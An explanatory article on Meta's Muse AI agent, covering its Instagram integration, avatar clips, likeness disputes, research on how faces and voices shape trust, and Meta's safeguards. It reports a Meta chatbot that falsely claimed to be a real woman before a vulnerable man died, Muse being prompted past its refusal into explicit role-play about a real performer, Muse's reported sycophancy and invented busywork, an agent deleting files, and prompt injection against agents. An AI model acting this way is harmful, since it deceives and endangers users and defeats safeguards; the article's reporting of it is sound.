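Nineteen days later, on 24 November, Meta began letting people chat with Muse in their Instagram direct messages, as Europa Press' *Meta comienza a integrar su agente de IA Muse* (2026) also reported. *Meta Brings Muse Into Instagram DMs* (Faisal, 2026) lists five countries: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore. Muse appears in the inbox as an ordinary chat thread, which also shows up in the main Muse app, so a user can start a plan in one app and finish it in the other.

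People can send Muse a saved video of a holiday destination to get an itinerary, a recipe to get a grocery list, or a post about a product to get a price comparison. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* that Instagram will prompt people to use the agent to sort through what they have saved. TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs* also lists catching up on memes as a use, and says the help is based on the user's activity.

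The chat raises different privacy questions from a dance clip because it gives Muse material from Instagram, while the clip shows followers something from Muse. Someone worried about how much Meta's agent knows has more reason to think about the chat.

### Which model makes the dance

Meta has at least two technologies that might produce the clips, and it isn't clear which one the company uses. IT之家 links Muse Realtime Avatar only to live conversation and doesn't identify a model for the dances.

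Muse Realtime Avatar can already draw the user's chosen figure, and its vertical picture is almost the right shape for an Instagram Story. Enlarged to a Story's standard width of 1,080 pixels, its 448-by-768-pixel picture would be about 1,851 pixels high, 69 short of the full 1,920. But the model times its movements to speech, while a dance has to follow music. It also has to work fast enough for a conversation, which is unnecessary for a clip because the user can wait.

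Muse Video, Meta's model for generating video, is the other obvious candidate. In *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), Meta previewed the model on 7 July, with sound included, and said it would come "soon" to creators and the Meta AI app. At the time, it ranked third for generating video from text on Arena, where people vote on the output of competing models. Meta also acknowledged that the model was weak at matching sound to picture and making fast motion physically accurate. Both weaknesses would be obvious in a dance, for example if a foot slid across the floor or landed after the beat. Meta had four months to improve the model before November.

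A third method is to copy the movement from a recording. In 2023, researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba demonstrated this with a system called Animate Anyone, which takes one picture of a character and a sequence of stick-figure poses, and draws the character in each pose. A company could record a dancer once and apply the routine to thousands of avatars, which would suit a menu of set dances. The method would work less well for Mister Business, the three creatures in a trench coat, because a human stick figure doesn't include poses for the two underneath.

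### Who can see a shared clip

Other users cannot see a user's exchanges with the agent inside the Muse app. Anyone on Instagram can view a Story from a public account, but only approved followers can view one from a private account. Users can narrow the audience further with Instagram's Close Friends list. The 24-hour limit offers little protection because any viewer can record the screen and post the copy elsewhere.

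A dance is fairly safe to share because it presumably contains the avatar and some music, but nothing the user has discussed with the agent. The screen recordings of calls that early users posted are riskier. A recording of a practice job interview, for example, might include the user's work history and a recruiter's name.

The clips can also reach people who have never chosen to use Muse. Instagram accepts users from the age of 13, so teenagers will see the cuddly dancing creature when their friends or relatives post it. Fairplay objected to "kids mascots" five weeks before the dance feature came out, but the objection applies more strongly to a mascot that appears in Stories than to one that stays inside an app for running errands.

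That reach gives Meta free advertising. Its executives were already making Muse memes. On the day of the voice release, Zuckerberg posted a video on X of an open-mouthed duck nestling against Muse, with a caption saying this was him after today. 智东西 took it as a joke about being unable to stop talking to the agent.

### Labels and rules

Meta has two ways of marking AI-generated clips, and the first is a visible label. Meta's 2024 rules require users to disclose photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that they have digitally created or altered. Meta also adds an "AI info" label itself when it detects signs that AI generated the content.

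The duty to disclose is unlikely to cover a dancing Jolly, which nobody could mistake for real footage, but it might well cover an avatar that looks like a person. Meta would know which clips were shared directly from Muse, so it could label them all without relying on users. Neither its announcement nor IT之家 mentions such a label, so it is unclear whether the dances carry one.

Meta's other method is an invisible watermark called Content Seal. In July, Meta was adding it to images made with its Muse Image generator in the Meta AI app and on the Meta AI website. Meta says the mark survives cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots. The company planned to extend it to video "soon", and by November it was putting an invisible watermark in the live avatar's video, so the dance clips may have one too. An invisible watermark helps only people who check the file with a detection tool, not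 followers who just watch the Story.

Meta's content rules probably apply even before the user shares anything. In its instructions for adding voices to AI videos in Meta AI and Vibes, its feed of short AI-generated clips, Meta warns that interactions with AI are subject to its Community Standards and Terms of Service. It also tells users to be careful with images, especially those of young people. These instructions cover other products, but Meta is unlikely to be more permissive with Muse.

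Once the clip is on Instagram or Facebook, other people can report it and Meta can remove it under the Community Standards. WhatsApp has its own terms, and its private messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta generally can't inspect a clip there unless someone in the chat reports it. If a user downloads the clip and posts it on X or TikTok, those companies' rules apply. Any label that Instagram displayed alongside the video doesn't carry over, though a watermark in the picture itself could.

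### Avatars that resemble real people

IT之家 reported that users can choose a person as their Muse avatar, but Meta's November announcement doesn't specify whether they may choose a real person. A user might reasonably want the agent to look like themselves, but making it look like a colleague and sharing the dancing avatar to an Instagram Story would be harder to justify.

Meta's treatment of celebrity chatbots suggests what it might allow. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's apps hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other stars without their permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's own tool, and a Meta employee had made at least three. A spokesman told Reuters that the company banned direct impersonation of public figures but allowed parodies if they were labeled. Meta deleted about a dozen of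 the bots shortly before the report appeared.

If Meta applies the same rule to Muse, a user could make an avatar of a famous singer dance as long as the clip was plainly a parody. The rule would do little to help the colleague, who isn't a public figure and may never see the clip.

Meta faced a larger dispute over the use of people's likenesses in July 2026, two months before it launched the Muse agent. The dispute was about Muse Image, a new image model that shares the agent's name but was available through the separate Meta AI app. The model came with a feature that let people tag an Instagram account in a request and include its owner in the generated picture. Instagram's *New Effects in Stories from Meta AI* (2026) presented the feature as something to use with friends, with examples such as birthday cards and memes about a group trip.

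People could use the feature to tag any adult with a public account, not just friends, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), and Meta didn't notify the person in the picture. Anyone who objected had to turn off a setting under "Sharing and Reuse", which at first was possible only on a phone.

Critics objected mainly to that default. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. J.B. Branch, who directs its work on AI policy, argued that people should not wake up to find that their face had become raw material for a stranger's experiment. CAA, a talent agency, wanted clear, documented consent before anyone used a person's name, image or voice, and said artists should be able to set terms and monitor the use. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA recommended that all Instagram users, not just its members,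 opt out, and posted instructions.

Meta replied that the generator had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Wang told Axios that the company was receiving a lot of feedback and being "thoughtful" about what to do next.

The protections could stop someone from making a degrading picture, but the critics also objected to harmless pictures that the subject had never agreed to. Even a cheerful birthday card uses a person's face. The opt-out was a poor substitute for consent because people had to know about the feature to opt out, and Meta did not tell them when someone used their likeness.

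Meta backed down and withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after launching Muse Image. In an update to its original post, Instagram wrote that the company had meant to provide a useful creative tool and give people control, but that the feature had "missed the mark". The withdrawal did not affect the more than 30 new photo effects for Stories, which also used Muse Image.

The decision removed an easy way to put another Instagram user into an AI picture, but it did not settle what people may do with photographs they already have. Meta had advertised Muse Image's ability to combine people from several reference pictures, and a user could upload a screenshot of a friend's profile instead of tagging the account. Users could do the same with a Muse avatar if Meta lets them build one from a photograph. The friend would then have no tag to block, and might first learn of the likeness by seeing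 it dance in someone's Story.

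## What a face and a voice do to trust and attachment

Meta gives two reasons for the talking avatar: users can see that the agent is following along, and rehearsing a job interview aloud "makes it feel more like the real thing".

The second reason has little to do with the face. In Meta's demonstration, which 智东西 describes, the candidate tells the hiring manager in the cowboy hat about ten years in sales. The pressure comes from having to answer aloud, which the candidate would also have to do on a voice-only call. Even the first reason is only partly visual, since people on the telephone murmur "mm-hm" to show that they are following, and an agent could do the same.

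Critics worry that a likeable figure will earn more trust than the agent deserves. Justin Joseph, the public relations professor, told Sataua that people may infer from a cute, friendly character that the agent is also "safe, trustworthy, easy to use" before they have had much chance to judge its work. They may also come to treat it as a companion more than as software. Dellinger (2026), in *Don't Believe His Lies*, was ruder about it the day after Zuckerberg's keynote, and warned that Jolly could "chibi-wash" Meta's image. (Chibi is a Japanese style of drawing small, big-headed, cute figures.)

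With an ordinary chatbot, misplaced trust may leave the user with a wrong answer. A Muse user might also give the agent access to an inbox, or approve a payment without reading the total. Some trust is necessary, because an agent can't manage a calendar without access to it. But in a Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites, 72% of respondents would not share their card details, and only 31% would let an AI agent do their shopping even if it understood their taste. A face would do harm if it made users trust the agent more without the agent being any more reliable.

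A good test would therefore keep the agent the same and change only what people see or hear. No one appears to have published such an experiment with Muse, so the evidence comes from other systems.

### Four weeks with a voice

The best evidence on voice comes from a trial that Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in March 2025. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive, engaging one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the user.

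People who heard the engaging voice in the trial did not end up worse off than those who typed, which counts against the idea that a warm voice draws people into an unhealthy attachment. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) notes that the trial found no significant effect of mode on loneliness or on socializing with real people. In some analyses, voice users even seemed less dependent than typists, though that advantage shrank among the heaviest users.

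More worryingly, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, whichever version they had. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, so we can't tell from the trial whether heavy use caused these outcomes.

The trial also provides little evidence about extreme cases. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of only a little over five minutes a day, whereas one early Muse user reported talking to Muse daily, sometimes for more than an hour at a time. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and its version of ChatGPT had no face and no access to anyone's email.

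Other research shows that people can become strongly attached to an AI without much of a body. Hamada and Gu describe interviews with 18 people who had made friends with Replika, a companion chatbot. Most began out of curiosity and confided more as their trust grew. Another team analysed 54,861 posts and surveyed 1,452 people about two product changes: Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's release of GPT-5. Complaints and demands for the old version increased after both. People knew the models GPT-5 replaced mainly through text, so what they missed can't have depended on a face.

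People can also become attached to a robot with a body even if it hardly converses with them. A Buddhist temple in Chiba, Japan, held memorial services for nearly 900 AIBO robot dogs between 2015 and 2024, after their owners could no longer get them repaired.

Muse has both a face and a voice, which makes the GPT-5 episode awkward for Meta. A user who has grown fond of an orange cat controls how it looks, but Meta controls the model behind it. An update could make the cat behave very differently without changing its appearance.

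### Adding a face

The experiment closest to the worry about Muse is *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), in which 576 Americans chose twice between more and less sustainable products. Between the two choices, five groups conversed with an AI for at least five minutes, and a sixth had no conversation. Four of the five spoke aloud, each with a different figure on the screen: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. The fifth typed to a chatbot.

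People who talked with any of the four figures moved further towards the sustainable products than people who typed to the text chatbot. In the regression, the difference was between 0.398 and 0.604, depending on the figure. The difference from people who had no conversation was almost the same, between 0.401 and 0.609, which implies that typing to the chatbot hardly affected people's choices.

The most useful comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because both had an ordinary personality, the same facts about packaging and the same short turns, and neither used a famous person's way of persuading. The woman still shifted people's choices more than the chatbot did. Something about seeing and hearing the AI made the difference, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the face and the voice, because everyone who saw a face also heard a voice and spoke aloud.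 The choices were also hypothetical, since nobody bought or received a product.

Even so, choosing a product on a screen after a friendly chat is very close to what Muse is for. If five minutes with an avatar can nudge people towards greener packaging, it could presumably nudge them towards whatever else the agent recommends. Muse carries no advertising, but Wang told Axios in September that Meta was exploring "commerce opportunities" that could bring in more revenue.

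About two months later, 287 of the participants returned. Before they had another conversation, people in the beluga group were still choosing more sustainable products than people in the group that had never had one. But half the sample had dropped out by then, and some of the rest had taken part in an extra session in between, so the difference can't be attributed to the first conversation alone.

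Other results show less benefit from adding a face. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a study in which an embodied agent made people feel that somebody was there but did not reliably get them to choose healthier snacks. They also cite a study of Future You, a system that lets people talk to a simulation of their older selves, in which the text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects.

*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of a face, because every conversation had a voice and only some also showed a virtual human on the screen. Participants rated their trust at 7.5 out of 10 for the voice alone and 7.05 for the voice with the virtual human. They also rated the voice alone as more effective, at 8.15 compared with 7.2.

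The gap in trust is only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary), so it could easily be chance. The gap in effectiveness is larger, at roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The researchers didn't test whether either difference was statistically significant. A stiff virtual human could also lower ratings that a better one would raise. Still, the results don't support the idea that adding a face automatically makes people more trusting.

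The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because one measured what people chose and the other measured how much trust they reported. A person can rate an avatar as only moderately trustworthy and still follow its suggestion.

Written text may build trust more than an avatar's appearance does. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), people watched videos of a medical avatar answering questions. The written answer at the bottom of the screen contributed most to their trust, perhaps because the sound wasn't always clear. The avatar's hospital uniform contributed least, though its effect was still positive. Participants also trusted the avatar less when they imagined being the patient than when they imagined being a relative. Watching a video is a weak substitute for a conversation, but the result about text makes sense for Muse, since someone about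 to pay for a hotel has more reason to trust a written price and date than an avatar's clothes.

Hamada and Gu built Deskmate, a program that lets researchers test the effect of an avatar's face separately from the AI. It moves the avatar's mouth to match the audio from a commercial voice AI. Researchers can show some participants no avatar, others a still figure and others a moving one, while everyone uses the same AI. Hamada and Gu report no results yet and write that the avatar's effect still needs testing.

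Such an experiment measures the effect of the face together with everything it changes in the conversation, because a person who sees a face may talk differently, and the AI will then answer differently. That total effect is what matters in practice, but to find out what the face does by itself, researchers would have to play everyone the same recorded speech.

Meta could test this in practice more easily than anyone else. Muse already offers voice-only and full-screen calls, so Meta could randomly choose which opens first and compare how much people confide, how many purchases they approve and how many they later regret.

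### A cartoon or a human likeness

A cartoon avatar may not be a safer choice than a realistic one, though users might expect a furry creature to keep reminding them that they are talking to software. *Wait for It* (2026), a paper about delays in virtual-reality agents, describes research in which people felt more strongly that they were with somebody when the other party's image was less humanlike. This matches a 2003 experiment by Kristine Nowak and Frank Biocca, who argued that a realistic image leads viewers to expect realistic behaviour, and that the sense of company fades when the behaviour falls short.

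That explanation differs from the uncanny valley because a realistic avatar may disappoint viewers without seeming creepy. Viewers expect very little from Jolly, so a timely nod is enough to exceed their expectations. But the 2003 images were much cruder than Muse's, and a live avatar that behaves convincingly might meet the expectations that a human face creates.

The whale experiment is only limited evidence here. The beluga was the only figure that improved people's environmental attitudes compared with no conversation, but it didn't significantly outperform the human figures, and all four had roughly the same effect on product choices. The researchers had deliberately given the humans an animated look too, so the experiment didn't include a realistic face. The whale also had a different script, about its own home and pod, and people may have remembered that story more than the rounded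 features.

For Muse users, replacing Jolly with a lifelike person would not necessarily make the agent more persuasive, and keeping Jolly offers no obvious protection.

### A week or two with Muse

Reviewers who used Muse for longer than a demonstration disagreed about how likable it was. Radochia liked it immediately, while The Verge's reviewer found that it worked and was creepy, according to the AInauten digest.

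In *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, a review for the design magazine Wallpaper*, Jonathan Bell (2026) was not won over after using Muse for a couple of weeks. Bell calls it a "virtual furball" and a more humanlike take on the AI assistant, whose chatty manner disguises the many layers of work underneath. Bell writes that other assistants have had characters, but the stakes are higher with Muse because Meta makes it. Bell also says that the permissions Muse needs to be of any use extend to some banking and shopping services.

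Bell's other complaints are about Muse's behaviour. The general view, according to the review, is that Muse pushes its way into conversations, can be extremely deferential and creates busywork around tasks that did not exist before. The deference bears most on trust. An agent that tends to agree with its user is pleasant to talk to, and a face that nods along would make the agreement feel warmer without making the advice any better. Each invented task also gives the user another reason to return.

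These accounts are useful evidence about annoyance and first impressions, but two weeks is too short to show whether someone has become dependent. Professional technology reviewers also have more practice than most people at resisting dependence.

### Meta's earlier characters

Meta has given AI systems appealing faces before. In September 2023 it introduced 28 AI characters in its messaging apps, some with the faces of celebrities playing invented people. The model Kendall Jenner appeared as a big-sister figure called Billie, and the rapper Snoop Dogg as a dungeon master for role-playing games. Fortune (2023) reported that when parents and therapists raised concerns about teenagers, Meta promised a guide for young users and an alert for parents the first time their teen talked to an AI character. Meta dropped the celebrity characters in 2024 and turned to tools that let people make their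 own.

In a May 2025 letter, more than 80 organizations called on Meta to stop offering AI chatbots to anyone under 18 (Fairplay, *Meta must stop harming kids with AI chatbots!*, 2025). Fairplay, a campaign group, said the bots exposed children to highly sexualized conversations.

Two Reuters reports on 14 August 2025 were more damaging. The first described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say. The document allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

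The second report was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose thinking had declined after a stroke. He had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a successor to the Jenner character. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and later died of his injuries. Meta declined to comment on the death or on why it let chatbots tell people they were real.

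Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers and would limit which characters they could use. In January 2026 it said it would pause teenagers' access to all AI characters.

Billie had no live voice or moving face, but a picture, a name and a stream of affectionate messages were enough to persuade a vulnerable man to set out for an apartment in New York to meet it. The character's claims about itself mattered far more than its lack of animation, and a rule against pretending to be human would have addressed the danger directly. Jolly, Muse's default character, at least doesn't pretend to be human, so people are unlikely to try to meet it.

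Users can still ask Muse to be someone else. Cole (2026), in *'No One Is Like This'*, reports a test by Vanniall, an adult performer who pretended to be a fan wanting to practise meeting her at a convention. Muse first refused to play a version of her who never said no, explaining that her professional work did not show what she would consent to in private. But it was willing to create a "fictional" version that was otherwise identical to her. Cole writes that, with some light prompting, Muse went on to a sexually explicit role-play and escalated the fan's advances, in a scene much like one in which a real fan had recently frightened Vanniall.

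Cole's account covers written messages and generated pictures, not the live avatar. But the refusals stopped within a single conversation, and Muse Voice lets users add a voice and a moving figure to the roles they request. The test also concerns adults, whom Meta's measures for teenagers don't protect.

### Limits on the agent

Muse is for people aged 18 and over, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. On 13 November, TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reported that child-safety campaigners see a severe risk to children and teenagers in an adult product that looks like a customizable toy. They are also worried about the Muse Charm. The age limit would address their concerns only if it kept children out, and Meta's launch announcement doesn't explain how the company checks a user's age.

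For adults, the strongest protections work regardless of how the user feels about the avatar. Meta says Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. When Muse pays through Link, Stripe's payment service, the shop receives a single-use card number. Link also covers damaged or lost goods and returns on eligible purchases.

Sheasha (2026), a vice-president at Meta, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the company designed the system on the assumption that the agent might be under attack. An email or web page can contain hidden instructions meant for the agent, which is called prompt injection. So a separate set of models inspects the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model, and the agent can't override Sentinel. Meta pays outsiders up to $300,000 for finding flaws, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

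Sheasha also writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Expertise doesn't always protect people from such mistakes. Axios reported that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an agent from another system, OpenClaw, deleted files from her computer after she gave it access to her email.

Requiring approval before Muse sends an email or makes a purchase protects users only if they pay attention. A charming avatar can't influence Sentinel, but it might make users more likely to approve requests by reflex, which Meta's executives already feared. The experiments on faces are most relevant to this step, if they apply to Muse at all.

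Meta can use people's interactions to train its models unless they opt out, so someone who confides more in a friendly voice than in a blank text box will give Meta more training material by default. Users can tell Muse to forget particular things, and Meta says it does not share their conversations, or the data on their virtual machine, with its ad systems. For now users have to rely on Meta's word, but in September it promised a version by the end of the year that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that even Meta couldn't read it.

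In its November announcement, Meta names no safeguard specific to voice or avatars and does not say whether it keeps recordings of what users say aloud. Sheasha's post describes the system as it stood in September, two months before the voice release. Meta outlined safeguards for the Muse Wonder models in October (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*), but that was also before users could talk to the agent. The invisible watermark in the avatar's video does not help a user who trusts the avatar too much.

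A safeguard for that user can be simple. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite research in which people seldom noticed a chatbot manipulating them but complied less after a well-timed warning. Muse could similarly pause the avatar when money is involved and show the amount, the seller and the date in plain text.
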